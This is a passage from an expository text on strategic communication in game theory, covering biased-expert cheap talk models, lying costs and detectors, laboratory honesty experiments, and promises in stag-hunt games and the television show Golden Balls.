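3. If the numbers match, the candidate says whether he is better at sales or accounts and gets that job. If they differ, he says no more and gets the general job.

A salesman who follows this plan has an even chance of getting 1 or 4, which averages 2.5 and beats the 2 he would get by claiming to be a researcher. A researcher who lies has an even chance of getting the general job, worth 4, or a job he is bad at, worth 0. That averages 2, so he gains nothing by lying.

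| | Most that any single message can achieve | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 2 | 2.67 |
| Sales and accounts candidates, on average | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Research candidate | 2 | 2 |

The lottery has to come between the two signals. It makes the first answer risky enough to put off the researcher, but still attractive to the other two. If the candidate revealed his field at once, the lottery could no longer determine whether the employer learns it. The employer can't replace the lottery by randomising himself. Once he knows that the candidate isn't a researcher, he strictly prefers the general job to either specialised one, so he has no reason to choose at random.

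The candidate and the employer also want different outcomes from the lottery. After the first answer, the candidate hopes for the general job, while the employer would rather learn his field. If the candidate could raise the chance of the general job to 60 percent, a researcher who lied would expect a payoff of 2.4, and the employer could no longer believe the first answer. A trusted mediator could toss the coin for them, but they don't need one if they make their announcements simultaneously.

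Some outcomes require a conversation with no fixed limit. In Forges's job interview example, the candidate does much better, whatever his type, if he and the interviewer can alternate signals and lotteries until they reach a stopping point. Every such conversation ends, but no maximum number of rounds agreed in advance would be enough. Delay can also help an informed player who can prove what he says. In an example from Forges and Koessler (2008), he does better by presenting his proof in a later round than at the start.

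The number of different messages the players can send matters only when both have secrets. If only one side is informed, two messages to choose from are enough, because the players can spell out anything longer over several rounds. Amitai (1996), in *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, proved that when both sides are informed, for any number n, there are equilibrium payoffs that the players can reach only if they have at least n messages to choose from in each round.

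## Advice from a biased expert

A stock analyst whose employer wants a company's business has a reason to rate its shares a little too highly, even if he would rather not ruin the clients who read his ratings. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) gives the example of Henry Blodget, who covered internet companies for Merrill Lynch during the dot-com bubble. His scale ran from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell", and from 1999 to 2001 he gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5. A client who knew this could still learn something from the difference between a 1 and a 3, though less than the scale seemed to offer.

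Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from an adviser whose interests differ slightly from hers. In the standard version of their model, the expert knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener doesn't know it and has to choose an action a. She wants a to equal θ, but the expert wants it to equal θ + b, where b is a bias that both of them know. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and his or her ideal:

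$$\text{listener: } -(a-\theta)^2,\qquad \text{expert: } -(a-\theta-b)^2 .$$

Before she acts, the expert can send her any message for free.

### Why the advice comes in intervals

Suppose b is 1/20 and the listener takes the expert at his word. If his number is 0.40, he will say 0.45. If she learns to subtract 0.05, he will say 0.50, and so on. She can therefore learn only roughly where the number lies. If she acts only on a few broad messages, such as "low", "middle" and "high", the expert can no longer exaggerate slightly. He must choose between an action that is somewhat too low for him and one that is much too high.

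To find the broad messages that work, divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals with cut-offs $c_0=0, c_1, c_2$ and so on up to 1. When the listener hears which interval the number is in, her best action is the midpoint. An expert whose number is exactly at the cut-off $c_i$ must be indifferent between the interval below and the interval above, or experts just to one side of it would lie. His ideal action therefore has to be halfway between the two midpoints:

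$$c_i+b=\frac12\left(\frac{c_{i-1}+c_i}{2}+\frac{c_i+c_{i+1}}{2}\right),
\quad\text{so}\quad c_{i+1}-c_i=(c_i-c_{i-1})+4b .$$

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length w, their lengths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b<1 .$$

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the same condition with the bias on the listener's side.

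With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the players can use at most three.

| Expert's number | Message | Listener's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "Low" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "Middle" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "High" | 0.733 |

An expert whose number is 0.45 would like an action of 0.50. Saying "middle" would lead to an action 0.20 too low, and saying "high" would lead to one 0.23 too high, so he truthfully says "middle". The low message is the most precise because the expert is tempted to overstate the number, so he is easy to believe when he says it is low.

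The listener's average loss equals the variance that remains after she hears the message. It is about 0.016 here, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing. With a smaller bias, the players can use more intervals:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Shortest and longest interval | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.031 |
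| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 and 0.26 | 0.0033 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.003 and 0.09 | 0.0003 |

When the bias b is small, the variance remaining after the advice is close to b/3. The advice becomes exact only as the bias approaches zero, and once the bias reaches a quarter of the whole range, the advice gives the listener no information.

The expert's words are arbitrary. As Dean remarks, he could use the names of football teams. There are also always less informative equilibria, including one in which the expert babbles and the listener ignores him. But Crawford and Sobel showed that, under assumptions this example meets, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals when asked before the expert learns his number.

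### Vague, but not misleading

After each message, the listener's action equals the average of the numbers that lead the expert to send it. Her action is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the errors cancel on average. With b = 1/20, her action averages 0.5, as does θ. The expert therefore fails to raise her average action, even though he always wants an action above θ. She isn't deceived, because she correctly believes that the number could be anywhere in the interval.

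The vagueness also hurts the expert. His average loss is the remaining variance plus b², or 0.018 when b = 1/20. If he could commit to telling the exact truth, his loss would be only 0.0025.

The listener can always ignore the expert and choose 1/2, for a safe payoff of −0.083. If she acts on the three messages, an expert who wanted to hurt her could send whichever one led her furthest from the truth. She would then lose 0.378 on average, so her vulnerability is 0.29. But an expert with a bias of 1/20 wouldn't want to do this, because he would lose slightly more than her, about 0.397 on average.

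She could also let the expert decide. He would choose θ + b, and she would lose b², or 0.0025, less than a sixth of what she loses when she only listens to him. In this example, handing over the decision is better than taking advice whenever the bias is small enough for his advice to be informative, and better than deciding alone until b exceeds about 0.29. But she has to know the bias. If she hands over the decision thinking that the bias is 0.05 when it is 0.5, she can't protect herself by discounting what he says.

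A decision maker who expects to consult the same expert repeatedly can reward honesty later. But Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) found in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that she has to give the expert some of the benefit if the two can renegotiate.

### When plain talk fails

An unreliable channel can help players communicate. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example of Myerson's in which two players can communicate by a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, but not by speaking directly.

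The same trick works on an expert whose bias is 0.3, too large for ordinary talk. Suppose his pigeon gets lost one time in ten, and he sends it only if his number is above about 0.116. If the pigeon arrives, the listener chooses 0.558. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether the number is low or the pigeon is lost, so she chooses 0.274. An expert with a number of 0.05 wants an action of 0.35, which is closer to 0.274 than to 0.558, so he sends nothing. If the pigeon were reliable, the listener would know from silence that the number was low and choose a much lower action, so this expert would send the pigeon too. With the unreliable pigeon, the remaining variance is 0.070, compared with 0.083 without communication.

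Blume and colleagues proved that a small amount of noise can improve on plain talk for almost every level of bias, and that the right amount works as well as any mediator could. They also describe a method by Krishna and Morgan in which a jointly controlled lottery, like the one the job candidate and the employer used, decides whether the expert will say more.

Honesty is harder to sustain when haggling over a price. The expert with a low number stays honest because he doesn't want the highest possible action, but every buyer wants the lowest possible price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) proved in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* that when a seller is selling a single good to a single buyer, talking before the seller names a price can't make either of them better off. In their model, the seller can commit only to the price she posts, and the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent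 of each other.

In their example, the good is worth $100 to the buyer with probability 0.05, $50 with probability 0.30 and $10 with probability 0.65. It costs the seller $40 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Without talk, she always charges $50, and on average she earns $11.90 and the buyer gets a surplus of $2.50. The buyer proposes a code in which he says A if his value is $100 or $10, and B if it is $50. After B, she should charge $50. After A, she should charge $100 if her cost is $40, and $10 if it is zero. If both followed the code, her average profit would rise to $15.60 and his average surplus to $2.70.

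The plan fails because the buyer who values the good at $50 would say A. Saying B earns him nothing, while saying A gives him a 60 percent chance of buying at $10, for an average surplus of $24. The seller can foresee this, so she ignores what he says.

Talk can create value once the buyer cares about more than the price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a dealer with one car, which cost $30 and is either red or blue. The buyer doesn't yet know the colour. Half of all buyers are sticklers, who will pay $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who will pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. Buyers are equally likely to prefer red or blue.

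| | Dealer's average profit | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No talk: the dealer charges $46 | $8 | $0.50 |
| The buyer first names a favourite colour | $9 | $2 |

If the buyer names the colour of the car, the dealer drops the price to $40 to attract the sticklers; otherwise she charges $46. A buyer can't just ask for the lower price, because he doesn't know which answer will produce it. The example barely works, because an enthusiast gains $4 on average whether he tells the truth or lies. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser also found that talk can help when the seller has several goods or several units of one good, when she knows something that affects how much the buyer values the good, and when the two trade repeatedly.

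### Listeners who take advice literally

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the expert's bias and allows for it. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) asked what happens if a share α of listeners believe whatever they hear and the expert can't tell whether he is facing one of them.

On a scale with no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which an expert with the number x reports

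$$x+\frac{b}{\alpha}.$$

Sophisticated listeners subtract b/α from the expert's number and learn the true one. The expert could push their estimates higher by exaggerating more, but that would also raise naive listeners' estimates, which are already higher than he wants. With b = 0.05 and a quarter of listeners naive (α = 0.25), he adds 0.20 to every number. Naive listeners end up 0.20 above the truth, which is 0.15 more than he wants. At that point, the gain from moving sophisticated listeners a little higher exactly offsets the harm from moving naive ones.

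Naive listeners therefore make precise advice possible for sophisticated ones, but are themselves misled. Unlike the attacker in the Normandy game, who wanted believers to be as wrong as possible, the expert wants them to be only slightly wrong, so their gullibility limits how far he distorts his advice.

If the scale has a maximum, the expert can't exaggerate high numbers by the full amount. With the same numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, he can't add 0.20 to anything above 0.80. Ottaviani and Squintani constructed an equilibrium in which he reveals low numbers exactly and groups high ones into intervals. The range of numbers he reveals exactly shrinks as naive listeners become rarer. Teaching people to distrust experts can therefore reduce the information that everyone gets, while reducing the expert's bias does not.

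A listener can benefit from underestimating the expert's bias. Suppose the bias is 0.20, but the listener thinks it is 0.05 and responds to "low", "middle" and "high" as in the three-interval equilibrium. The expert never says "low", and he says "high" whenever his number is above 0.317. He manipulates her into an action that is too high by nearly 0.10 on average. Yet her average loss is only 0.039, while in the best equilibrium with the true bias known it would be 0.061. His loss also falls, from 0.101 to 0.041. Both do better because, if she knew the true bias, she would be so suspicious that he could tell her very little.

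### When lying has a price

An auditor may catch a false report, faking accounts takes work, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) builds such deterrents into Crawford and Sobel's model.

The effect is easiest to see on an endless scale, where a lie of size d carries a penalty of kd² for the expert. In one equilibrium, he adds b/k to every true value and the listener subtracts it. His lies don't mislead her, but he still loses b²/k. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, he exaggerates by 0.05 and loses 0.0025. If the penalty for a lie of any given size is ten times smaller (k = 0.1), he exaggerates by 0.50 and loses ten times as much. Honesty wouldn't help him, because the listener expects exaggeration and would infer a value below the truth.

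Kartik studied scales with a top and a bottom. In his main equilibria, almost every expert exaggerates. Their claims still reveal low numbers exactly, but experts with high numbers crowd together at the top of the scale. If the penalty for lying is very large, nearly all experts say something close to the truth. As it becomes very small, their claims become extreme and the crowding severe. Kartik also found that if the penalty isn't too small, the listener can do better by getting the expert's advice than by letting him decide, whatever his bias.

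In Bertomeu's *Private Languages* (2026), the expert's penalty for a report depends on something only he sees. For instance, an analyst has to justify a price target with his own valuation model, so he is penalized for moving the target away from what the model produces, even if the model is wrong. He may also attach a label such as "buy" or "hold" without penalty, and the same price target then means something different under each label.

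Bertomeu proved that when the bias is very small, adding the costly number to the label makes both players worse off. The labels are already so narrow that the number adds little. The number also makes the higher label more attractive to an expert on the borderline, so the labels have to become wider to keep him honest. The extra loss is tiny, about a hundredth of the total in one numerical illustration. In an example where the bias is larger, at half a standard deviation of the expert's private information, both players do better with the label and the number together than with either alone. The comparison assumes that the expert picks the label before he sees the output of his model.

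### Lies that leave evidence

A listener may have a way to spot lies, such as an email filter that flags suspicious messages. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect detector to a game with a sharper conflict. The sender knows whether a fact is 0 or 1, the receiver wants to guess it, and the sender wants her to guess wrong. One application is the honeypot, a decoy computer that a defender disguises as a real one to trap attackers, who have tools for recognising decoys.

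The detector sounds an alarm with probability β after a lie and with the lower probability α after an honest message. If the two probabilities were equal, the receiver would learn nothing from the alarm, and the messages would be cheap talk. With a perfect detector, the sender couldn't lie successfully.

Suppose the receiver believes every message unless the detector raises an alarm. If the detector has a false-alarm rate of α and catches a share β of lies, she is right with probability 1 − α when the message is honest and β when it is a lie. With a detector that catches 80 percent of lies and raises false alarms on 20 percent of honest messages, she is right 80 percent of the time whatever the sender does. This helps explain why Pawlick and colleagues found that receivers do best when the two error rates are equal.

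Now suppose the detector catches 95 percent of lies but also flags 40 percent of honest messages. A sender who wants to mislead this receiver should tell the truth, because the truth fools her 40 percent of the time and a lie only 5 percent. Pawlick and colleagues proved that detectors that catch more lies but raise more false alarms encourage more honesty. However, the sender never fully reveals the fact in equilibrium, since he would then always want to switch his messages.

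In some of the numerical examples, a more accurate detector benefits the deceiver. This would be impossible in a zero-sum game. Here the two players rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but one may care more than the other about a particular mistake.

### How honest people are

Most of these models assume that people mind lying only because of its consequences. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) tested this by pairing a sender with a receiver. Options A and B each paid both people, but only the sender knew the amounts. The sender told the receiver which option would earn her more, and she then chose one. Most receivers followed the advice, and they never learned what the sender stood to gain. Gneezy also had other people choose between the same payments directly, without having to lie.

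| Option A | Option B | Senders who lied to get B | People who chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

Fewer people would lie for B than would choose it outright, so the lie itself put some people off. People also lied less when it cost the other person $10 instead of $1, and more when they stood to gain $10. Gneezy concluded that people weigh the consequences of a lie for both sides. Hurkens and Kartik later pointed out that the figures also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives 55, 40 and 58 percent, which are much closer together than the raw rates of lying.

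Experiments on biased advice find a similar reluctance. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, varied how far the sender's preferences differed from the receiver's. As Crawford and Sobel predicted, less information got through as the difference grew, and average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders revealed more, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory allows. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, report that 25 years of experiments support the predicted effect of diverging preferences but give little or no support to the exact equilibrium.

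Level-k reasoning offers one explanation. Suppose the sender wants the action to be one higher than the true number. A level-0 sender reports the number itself, a level-1 sender adds one to fool a trusting receiver, and a level-2 sender adds two to fool a receiver who subtracts one. Each sender reports a specific number instead of a broad interval, so a receiver who knows roughly how far people exaggerate can recover much of the truth. Lafky, Lai and Lim contrast this account with one based on a taste for honesty, and note that both could apply. Limited reasoning does seem to matter, since in *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, behaviour came closer to equilibrium when the game had three possible numbers instead of five.

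### The truth in the sender's eyes

Wang and colleagues looked for the missing information in senders' eyes. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number S from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who chose an action A from 1 to 5. With a bias b of 0, 1 or 2, which both players knew, the payoffs in points were

$$\text{receiver: }110-20\,|S-A|^{1.4},\qquad \text{sender: }110-20\,|S+b-A|^{1.4}.$$

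| Bias | What the sender reveals in the most informative equilibrium | Receiver's average points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number | 110 |
| 1 | Only whether the number is 1 | 91 |
| 2 | Nothing | 81 |

Biased senders exaggerated. They reported a 1 in only 8 percent of 208 rounds, although the true number was equally likely to be any of five possible values. Their messages were still more informative than they would be in equilibrium.

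Every four milliseconds, a head-mounted camera recorded where the sender was looking on a screen of payoffs and how wide his pupils were. Senders looked at their own payoffs more than the receiver's, and spent too much time on the row for the true number. The bigger the lie, the more their pupils widened around the moment they sent it. This could reflect guilt or mental effort. Wang and colleagues thought effort was more likely, because people who appeared to reason through more steps also looked at the payoffs those steps required.

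By combining the messages with the eye movements, the researchers could predict the true number about twice as often as in equilibrium. A receiver with these predictions would have earned 16 to 21 percent more, about 60 percent of the maximum possible gain from extra information. But no receiver saw the predictions. The senders had little reason to control their eye movements, and might have tried to if their opponents had been watching.

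Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldluecke (2018) describe this kind of leak as a potential gain for receivers at the senders' expense, which is true when a sender has been fooling a trusting receiver. But a sender would gain from the leak if the receiver ignores him, as in the equilibrium with a bias of 2. He averages 49 points if she always chooses 3, and would get 57 if his eyes revealed the number every time.

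A liar can also use his gaze to deceive. Many people, including professional interrogators, wrongly believe that liars avoid eye contact, and Hausfeld and colleagues point out that a liar might exploit this belief. He can look straight at the listener, who then trusts him more because she takes his gaze as a sign of honesty that he couldn't fake.

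## Promises before the choice in Split or Steal

Someone who makes a promise can still decide whether to make it true, unlike an expert advising on a fact he can't change. If the listener relies on the promise, the speaker may gain a new reason to keep it or a stronger reason to break it.

In 1990 Robert Aumann gave an example in which two players would both gain from an agreement, yet neither learns anything when the other accepts it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in an article also called *Cheap Talk*, tell it as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each decides in the morning whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. A hunter who goes after rabbits always catches some, and she catches more if the other hunts stag. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

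| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis can guarantee herself 7 by hunting rabbits. If she hunts stag she may get 0, so her vulnerability is 7, while success would bring her only 2 more than she gets when both hunt rabbits. If she thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability p, she should do the same only if

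$$9p > 8p + 7(1-p),\quad\text{that is, } p>\tfrac78 .$$

Suppose Calliope promises to hunt stag. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, so she has no reason to break the agreement if she expects Artemis to keep it. But Aumann noticed that she would make the same promise if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she gets 8 instead of 7 when Artemis leaves the rabbits to her. He concluded, in a passage quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

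### Promises worth keeping and promises worth believing

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties a credible promise might have. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when she means it.

| Promise | Self-committing | Self-signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty's telegram that he is getting off at Dover, in the mixed game | Yes | Yes |
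| Calliope's promise to hunt stag | Yes | No |
| A promise to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

Moriarty has no reason to send a false telegram, because it would send Holmes to the wrong station and both would get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player wants the other to cooperate whatever he plans himself, and he does better by defecting even if the other believes his promise. A promise to hunt stag falls between these cases, because a hunter also wants the other to hunt stag whatever he plans himself, but he does better by keeping his promise if the other believes it. Farrell and Rabin thought Aumann's argument had merit, but suspected that talk would still help considerably in getting both hunters to hunt stag.

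The payoffs partly support their suspicion. If Calliope plans to hunt stag, persuading Artemis to join her raises her payoff from 0 to 9. If she plans to hunt rabbits, it raises her payoff from 7 to 8. A dislike of lying worth slightly more than one point would therefore stop her from making a false promise, though it would hardly matter in a game where lying gained her many points. Charness cites a 1996 model by Hurkens that implies that even a very small dislike of lying could bring the players to the better equilibrium.

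The order of events may matter too. Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker decides what to do before deciding what to say. If Calliope has already set her rabbit traps, she can only gain by lying. But if she speaks first and thinks Artemis believes her, her best choice is to hunt stag, which gives her 9 instead of 8.

Business rivals face the same problem when one says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." A firm would like its rival to cut output even if it has no intention of doing so itself, so by Aumann's reasoning the invitation should be harmless to customers. Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that experiments generally support this caution.

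Even promises with both properties can fail if the two players make incompatible ones. If Holmes telegraphs "Canterbury" while Moriarty telegraphs "Dover", each message is credible alone, but together they don't settle which place the players will choose. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way. Rabin showed in 1994 that enough rounds of talk limit the damage. In every plausible equilibrium, each player then expects at least what he would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. Holmes can expect at least 1, compared with a safe payoff of 2/3, because he can always give in and let Moriarty choose.

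### Hunting stag in Barcelona and Manchester

Charness tested Aumann's argument with 252 people in Barcelona. They played ten rounds, with new random pairings each time. In the main version, one member of each pair marked on a slip which action he intended to take, and an assistant passed it to the other member. Both then chose. In another version, the sender recorded his choice before he filled in the slip. Charness also ran the game without messages, and had some people play a prisoner's dilemma with messages.

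| Version | Speakers who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

When the message came first, 94 percent of the speakers who promised to take the risk did so. That is above the 7/8 that a listener needs in Aumann's example, so listeners did better by believing them. In the prisoner's dilemma, only about one speaker in ten kept a promise to cooperate, which rules out the idea that people simply feel bound by what they have written down.

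Charness varied how much a player would lose by taking the risk alone. Both players got 90 points if they took the risk together and 70 each if they played safe. A player who took the risk alone got 50, 10 or 0, while the other got 80. The lone risk-taker's vulnerability, measured against the 70 points for playing safe, was therefore 20, 60 or 70 points. With messages, both players took the risk in 84, 88 and 86 percent of pairs, respectively, so people relied on a promise about as readily when they had much more to lose.

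Players took the risk much less often when the speaker had to choose before sending a message. Two of the six groups in this version almost always took the risk, two soon gave it up almost entirely, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, the strictest statistical test couldn't distinguish these results from those without messages. Charness saw no obvious theoretical reason for the order to matter, since the listener never sees the choice and a speaker who expects to send a persuasive message can plan for it. He thought choosing first might draw attention to the speaker's motive for lying.

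A similar experiment in Manchester supported Aumann much more strongly. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had both players announce their intentions simultaneously by computer before choosing. They compared two games in which each player got 1,000 points if both took a risk, and a player who took it alone got nothing. In the first game, a player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever the other did, so he had no reason to mislead anyone. In the second, he got 700 if the other also played safe and 900 if the other took the risk, so he had the same motive to lie as in Aumann's example.

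| | No motive to mislead | Aumann's motive to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Both took the risk, without announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Times both announced that they would take the risk | 148 | 130 |
| Times both then did so | 137 (93%) | 32 (25%) |

In the second game, both players promised to take the risk in 130 cases. In about 65 of these, one kept the promise and got nothing while the other took 900 points. In another 33 or so, both broke it. After such an agreement, players who took the risk averaged about 500 points and those who played safe about 800. Announcements made the best outcome more common, but they also encouraged players to take the risk with partners who then played safe, and they raised the share of pairs who failed to coordinate on either equilibrium from 27 to 47 percent.

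Charness repeated the second Manchester game in Barcelona with his one-way written messages, and in 84 percent of pairs both players took the risk, so the payoffs don't explain the difference between the two cities. Two-way talk isn't generally worse than one-way talk either. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1992) using the first Manchester game, 90 percent of pairs reached the best outcome with two-way talk, compared with 53 percent with one-way talk. Perhaps simultaneous promises are harder to interpret when both sides have a motive to mislead, or people trust handwriting more than a computer message, or students in Barcelona expected more of each other. Charness couldn't tell which of these explained the difference. Aumann was right that the motive to mislead can make promises unreliable, but wrong, at least for these players, that it always makes them uninformative.

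Removing the motive to lie isn't enough to produce the best outcome. Clark and colleagues tried a third game in which a player who meant to play safe wanted the other to play safe too. Players mostly kept their promises, but only about half of their announcements were for the risky action. In this game, playing safe together paid 900, and many players used their messages to agree on that instead of trying for 1,000.

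### Splitting and stealing on television

The British television programme *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009, ended with two contestants and a jackpot. After a short conversation, each secretly chose a ball marked "split" or "steal". With a jackpot of £10,000, a contestant's winnings were:

| | The other splits | The other steals |
|---|---|---|
| Split | £5,000 | £0 |
| Steal | £10,000 | £0 |

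In *Golden Balls*, a contestant loses no money by splitting if the other steals, because he gets nothing either way. His safe payoff is 0, so his vulnerability is 0 too. If the other splits, he gives up half the jackpot by splitting as well. In Aumann's game, a player who cooperates loses 7 if her partner doesn't and gains 1 if her partner does. The hunters in that game therefore have to worry about being let down, while the contestants are more tempted to steal as they become more confident that the other will split.

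van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416, half of the jackpots were below £4,300, and the largest was £100,150. Overall, 52.8 percent of finalists chose to split. Both split in 31 percent of episodes, one stole from the other in 44 percent, and both stole in 25 percent, so a quarter of the jackpots went to nobody.

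About half the finalists explicitly promised to split, and they were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than the others, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and the size of the jackpot. No other characteristic predicted a contestant's choice as well. Contestants who had already decided to split may have been more willing to promise it, so the promise itself may not have caused the choice. Either way, a promise helps a listener predict what the speaker will do.

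Yet contestants split no more often, and if anything slightly less often, when their opponent had made a promise. A promise shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about money, since he never does worse by stealing. For someone who has scruples about stealing, a convincing promise raises the amount he gives up by splitting from perhaps nothing to half the jackpot. But it should also encourage anyone who wants to repay honesty with honesty to split, so these effects could cancel. Van den Assem and colleagues thought it more likely that contestants couldn't predict each other or didn't try. They cite a study of a similar Dutch programme in which people who watched clips of the contestants rated those who went on to cooperate only seven percentage points more likely to do so than those who didn't.

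The earlier rounds gave contestants other evidence about each other. Four people started each episode with balls containing either a sum of money or the word "killer", and killer balls could shrink the jackpot. They made claims about the balls that only they could see, then voted somebody off, and afterwards everyone learned who had lied. About 40 percent of the eventual finalists had lied in the first round, but this neither predicted their final choice nor made their opponents less likely to split with them. Contestants seem to have treated these lies like bluffs in poker. By contrast, the 28 finalists whose opponent had earlier tried to vote them off were about 21 percentage points less likely to split, though with so few people the size of the effect is uncertain.

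Young men split less often than young women, by more than 20 percentage points at age 20. The gap closed with age, and from 46 onwards men were more likely to split.

### What large sums and an audience change

Laboratory experiments usually involve small payments to students. In *Correlates of cooperation in a one-shot high-stakes televised prisoners' dilemma*, Burton-Chellew and West note that both features are often criticised, so they studied *Golden Balls*, which had larger stakes and more varied players. When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73 percent of contestants split. The rate fell to about 45 percent for larger jackpots and hardly changed above £1,500.

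Still, £500 is a large payment by the standards of an experiment, and contestants appear to have thought of it as small because they could have been playing for far more. In the early episodes, when few contestants had seen the programme, doubling the largest jackpot they might have reached raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points, even when the actual jackpot was the same. Van den Assem and colleagues called this effect "big peanuts". Because of it, the split rate for a given sum may not hold in a setting where people are used to different amounts.

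The audience makes the overall split rate hard to interpret. A contestant might split to avoid looking greedy in front of millions of viewers, or steal to avoid looking like a fool. If the opponent steals, a contestant gets nothing either way, so even one who expects the worst can split to look generous. The 52.8 percent who split therefore include an unknown number who didn't trust their opponent at all. In Aumann's game, a player with such low expectations would have given up a payoff of 7 by cooperating. The producers also chose the contestants for their characters, and the contestants helped decide who reached the final.

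Comparisons between contestants, such as the link between promises and splitting, are safer to generalize from than the overall rate of splitting, because all contestants faced cameras and went through the same selection. But viewers could see who broke a promise, which may have made contestants more reluctant to lie outright than they would be in private.

### Words that leave a way out

A contestant who intends to steal has to say something when his opponent asks what he will do. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, suggested that people who dislike lying will choose words that they can later interpret as true. Instead of dividing statements into promises and everything else, they asked whether a statement was explicit and whether it was conditional. Simple examples of the four combinations would be:

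| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will split." | "I will split if you do." |
| Implicit | "I want us both to go home with something." | "If you're honest, you've nothing to worry about." |

A contestant who says "I will split" and then steals has lied, but one who says he wants both players to win something can steal and still claim he meant it. One who attached a condition can say he doubted the other would meet it. Turmunkh and colleagues found that contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to split. They concluded that the room a statement leaves for reinterpretation is a good sign of how far to trust cheap talk.

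Experiments on messages about facts find the same preference for evasion. In *Deceptive Communication* (2021), senders who wanted to mislead preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially if they could tell part of the truth. When Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026) asked people to take an oath of honesty in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, far more of them told the truth. Those who broke the oath avoided lies that others could detect and were ambiguous instead.

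Listeners can use this to protect themselves by asking for a plain answer, but a promise made in reply may be less informative than one the speaker freely chose to make. In the Dutch programme, Belot and colleagues (2010) found that contestants who volunteered a promise were more likely to cooperate, but those who promised because the host had asked were not.

### The man who said he would steal

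In one of the best-known episodes, Nick Corrigan and Ibrahim Hussein played for £13,600. Corrigan said he was going to steal, asked Hussein to split, and promised to give him half the money after the show. Hussein tried to persuade him that they should both split, but Corrigan kept saying he would steal. Hussein eventually chose to split. Corrigan also split, and each won £6,800.

If Hussein had believed an ordinary promise to split, he could have doubled his winnings by stealing. Corrigan's announcement that he would steal gave Hussein a reason to split instead. If Hussein believed it, stealing would bring him nothing, while splitting would leave Corrigan with money that he might share.

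Let s be the probability that Hussein gave to Corrigan's stealing, and r the probability that Corrigan would then pay him half. As shares of the jackpot, Hussein could expect

$$\text{split: }\frac{1-s}{2}+\frac{s\,r}{2},\qquad \text{steal: }1-s .$$

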